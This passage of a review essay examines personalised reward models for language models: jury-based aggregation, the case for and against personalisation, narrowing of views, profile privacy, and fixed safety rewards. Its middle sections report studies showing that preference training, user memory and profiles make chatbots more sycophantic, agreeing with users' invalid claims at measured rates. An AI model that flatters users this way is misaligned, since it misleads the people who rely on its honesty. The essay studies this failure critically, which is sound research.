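Freedman's test used simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The reward functions were six moral qualities, such as care, equality and respect for authority, and Freedman set the typical weights for each century by hand. Three quarters of the 16th-century jurors, for instance, were traditionalists who gave authority and purity the most weight. The fitted reward models ordered 86–91% of response pairs the same way as the jurors' true rewards. The test did not cover the harder part of the first stage, which is learning the functions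 from people's choices.

Juries of 30 then voted on responses to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. The four voting rules chose the same winner in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but in one of three cases when the jury mixed all three centuries. Freedman suggests that the voting rule may matter more when jurors are more diverse.

The evidence for that is thin. The 20th-century jurors disagreed with one another almost as much as the mixed jurors did (average rank correlations were 0.08–0.09 for the 20th-century jurors and 0.01–0.06 for the mixed ones), yet all four rules agreed on every question. The outcome also depended on which jurors were selected. On marriage, the answer that won most often with the mixed jury under instant-runoff voting won in only 41% of 200 random draws of jurors.

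To keep a jury current, Freedman proposes keeping only the jurors recruited in the latest $\omega$ rounds and proves a bound on how far the jury can then be from the present population. If the population's values move by at most $\delta$ per round, older jurors add at most

$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

to the error. A longer window gives a larger jury with older values. The bound has two further terms, for mistakes in the fitted weights and for the chance that a limited number of jurors is unrepresentative. The second of these can shrink slowly. At the rate Freedman cites, halving it with six reward functions could take about 32 times as many jurors.

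The bound covers only values that the fixed functions can express. If people begin to care about something new, refitting the weights cannot add it, so the developer has to learn new functions.

Real jurors may also be harder to tell apart than simulated ones. Eldagla and colleagues found that a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than another person's. If a jury's 30 reward models were fitted that way, they could all vote the same way.

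### The case for personal rewards and the case for limits

The position paper argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off, and lets people define their own values instead of accepting the majority's. This argument is plausible for style, which usually affects only the user, but it fails when a response affects other people, as when someone adapts a model to write abusive posts. It also depends on the method working for minorities, and the embedding that did best on average in Dong and colleagues' tests served the minority user poorly.

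In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) expect many of the same benefits but argue that they are closely tied to the risks. A more useful assistant may make people more dependent on it, and a more empathetic one may lead them to disclose more. Kirk and colleagues also warn that people whom the default serves badly could have to give the most feedback to correct it.

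One objection to personalisation is that nobody can audit or regulate a system that behaves differently for everyone. The position paper replies that developers can personalise within fixed limits, and that current models already behave inconsistently across users. Limits would help, but an auditor would still need to check that they hold for every profile.

Critics also fear manipulation, because a model that knows someone's values and emotional weaknesses could choose the argument most likely to persuade them. The paper responds that imposing the majority's preferences is also a kind of manipulation. It cites research in which heavy use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on contested questions by nearly 70%. That is a drawback of shared models, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a shared model has no record of one person's weaknesses to exploit.

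A third dispute is whether preferences are stable enough to learn. The position paper distinguishes fairly stable preferences, such as communication style, from those that depend on the situation, such as how much detail someone wants. The PRISM-X results partly support this, since participants' stated preferences were more stable than their individual ratings.

The paper acknowledges that satisfying stable preferences also carries a risk. People develop their values partly by meeting ideas they dislike, and a system that suits them perfectly may leave them no occasion to reconsider. The paper responds that many people also have preferences about their preferences, such as not wanting to live in a filter bubble, and that a system can learn these too. Choices between two responses are unlikely to reveal them, so the system would probably have to ask. Kirk and colleagues likewise do not assume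 that a model fitted to someone's behaviour gives them what they would endorse on reflection.

Both papers therefore favour personalisation within bounds. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers, and a lower tier cannot override a higher one. The law prohibits content such as incitement to genocide. Companies then set their own limits. One might allow politically partisan jokes, while another permits only centrist positions. Users control whatever remains, such as reading level. The position paper proposes setting the limits through transparent deliberation, with ways to contest them. The difference matters most for contested political content. Kirk and colleagues leave this largely to companies, and acknowledge that companies' motives include profit.

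### Flattery in choices and rewards

In PRISM-X, the policy with user embeddings and the policy trained on pooled choices both became more sycophantic. This points to preference training in general as a cause and does not show that personalisation made the sycophancy worse.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly people's choices favour agreement. They used a language model to score responses from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly validates the user). They then calculated how often the preferred response scored higher than the rejected one, minus how often it scored lower. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

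Some of this preference is appropriate, because the user may be right. When the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment it was −2.3, meaning people slightly preferred the less agreeable response.

An average gap can hide differences between people. If one annotator in ten always chose the more agreeable response and the others had no preference, the gap would be ten points. A shared reward model would learn a weak preference for agreement, while a personalised one could learn a strong preference for that one annotator. Community Alignment includes the user identifiers needed to check for such annotators.

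Named dimensions can also reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers trained some small Llama policies on scores from a judge that followed these instructions, and others on scores for the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, policies trained on the original values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values. For supportiveness alone, the difference was six percentage points.

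The researchers had picked values likely to produce this effect, and among 20 random values the effect went in both directions. But supportiveness resembles the qualities that developers choose to merge. Before training a "friendly" policy, a developer should check that the reward model does not score correcting the user as unfriendly.

### Chatbots that remember the user

Much of the recent research on flattery concerns chatbots that receive a user's profile or past conversations as text. These experiments do not involve personalised reward models.

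Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, recorded two weeks of chatbot use by 38 US students, who averaged 90 queries each. They asked five models for advice on ten situations from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong. The table shows the sycophancy rate without context and the change in percentage points when the model received the student's conversations or a memory profile extracted from them.

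| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the response, which may explain part of its effect. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more sycophantic when it received unrelated synthetic conversations, so not every increase depends on information about the user.

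Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a larger and more controlled test on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic users, each designed to invite agreement with a claim. Placing the matching user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and up to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims.

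*PersistBench* (2026) reports much higher failure rates, averaging 98.6% on financial questions, and finds that disabling the memory reduces them substantially. This reduction is more informative than the rates themselves, which depend heavily on how a benchmark chooses its questions. Developers who rely on older tests may miss the problem because, according to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), those tests mostly measure whether a system finds the relevant memory rather than whether it uses that memory well.

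The effect of personal context on a model's independence depends on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models with randomly chosen user personas. The personas generally made responses more emotionally validating. When users asked for personal advice, the models also questioned the users' assumptions more often, but in debates they became more open to the user's position. In a ten-round test with one model, challenges based on invented personal experience made it abandon its position more often than generic challenges did.

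Kelley and Riedl used stories from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues, and found that personas did not change whether models held the user responsible. One likely reason is that the personas had no connection to the person asking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly found that another user's profile had little effect.

A reward model that takes a persona as input might favour agreement for the same reasons, but these studies did not test one. A developer could test one on pairs of responses, one correcting a user's false claim and the other endorsing it. If the user's own profile raises the endorsing response's score more than someone else's profile does, the reward model has learned to reward flattery of that user.

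### Narrowing of views

Personalisation may also reduce the range of views a person sees. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* includes a test in which participants rated explanations of US policy, written with and without their past conversations as context. The explanations moved closer to a participant's views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, only when the model had correctly inferred that person's politics. The study did not measure whether the participants' own opinions changed.

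Over time, a personalised system could reinforce its own estimate of a person's preferences. If it shows only responses it expects the person to like, their later choices cannot reveal an interest in anything else. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that personalisation merely replaces one shared echo chamber with a small one for each user. A developer could reduce the risk by sometimes including responses outside the person's predicted taste, or by using Overton responses for contested questions and personalising only their style.

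### What a profile reveals and who can change it

The methods differ in what a user can find out about their own profile:

| Method | Can the user read the profile? | How can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|
| User embedding | No | By making more choices, followed by retraining |
| Latent variable | No | By giving the encoder different choices |
| Weights on discovered functions | Only if someone labels the functions | By making more choices, or directly if the labels are reliable |
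| Named dimensions or merging proportions | Yes | Directly, within the list offered |
| Written persona | Yes | By editing the text |

A user embedding is a stored profile, even though neither the user nor the developer can read it. The position paper criticises "black-box user embeddings" for this reason. It argues that users should be able to view, correct and delete what a system has learned about them, and that their stated preferences should override inferred ones. Deleting an embedding is easy, but doing so does not remove what the shared part of the model learned from that person's choices.

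A profile that people can't interpret can still reveal a user's politics. Jain and colleagues found that after two weeks of everyday questions, GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the political views of 71% of participants with some accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. A latent variable could carry similar information without anyone intending it. If people with the same politics tend to prefer the same tone, the encoder will give them similar values. Someone who knew the politics of a few hundred users could then train a classifier to predict everyone else's.

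Short profiles are not anonymous either. Ten weights, each rounded to low, medium or high, have 59,049 possible combinations, which could be enough to single out a person in a small town. Kirk and colleagues say that borrowing from similar users, as CoPL and P-GenRM do, may count as profiling, since it places people in categories without their consent.

The federated method from Koo and colleagues removes one privacy risk by keeping comparisons on users' devices. But it uses the encoder's estimates for other users, so information about each person still leaves their device. Xie and colleagues list efficient privacy protection as an unsolved problem in personalised training.

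Named dimensions give users the most control but restrict what they can ask for. Someone who wants fewer rhetorical questions cannot say so with sliders for brevity and friendliness. Wang and colleagues tried to make discovered functions readable with sparse experts, which lowered accuracy by two to three points in a controlled test. A written persona can include any request that can be put into words, but its description of the user may be too general to help. A system could combine these approaches by letting people set the preferences they can name and limiting how much the inferred ones can change the result.

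### Fixing some rewards for everyone

The position paper sorts behaviour into three groups. Style, format and level of expertise are suitable for personalisation. Value-laden and emotionally charged topics need safeguards, such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection of third parties should stay the same for everyone.

The simplest way to keep personalised responses safe is to add a fixed safety reward to the personal reward, but the personal reward can then outweigh it. Suppose a safe response scores 2 points more than an unsafe one on the fixed reward but 3 points less on the personal reward. The unsafe response wins by 1 point. A stricter method first removes every response below a safety threshold and uses the personal reward only to rank the rest.

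If the weights on shared functions are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe, no user's weights can reverse a preference that all the functions share. An auditor can therefore check a handful of functions instead of millions of profiles. This guarantee does not hold when weights can be negative, and user embeddings provide no comparable guarantee.

Merging can weaken a fixed safety reward. Under the quadratic assumption used earlier, a safety policy that makes up a quarter of a merge keeps 44% of its improvement. It is probably better to train every policy from a model that is already safe, and test the merged policies as well as the original ones.

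Barreto and colleagues point to another safeguard. If a personal reward model only chooses among responses from a shared language model, users can only receive responses that the shared model would write. This protection weakens as the number of responses grows. If 1% of the shared model's responses are harmful, a set of 16 has a 15% chance of containing at least one harmful response, and a set of 64 has a 47% chance. Training a policy on the personal reward removes the protection.

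People also disagree about what is harmful, so they need a shared decision about which rewards to keep the same for all users. Personal reward models could inform that decision by estimating whose preferences a proposed rule would override, and how often.
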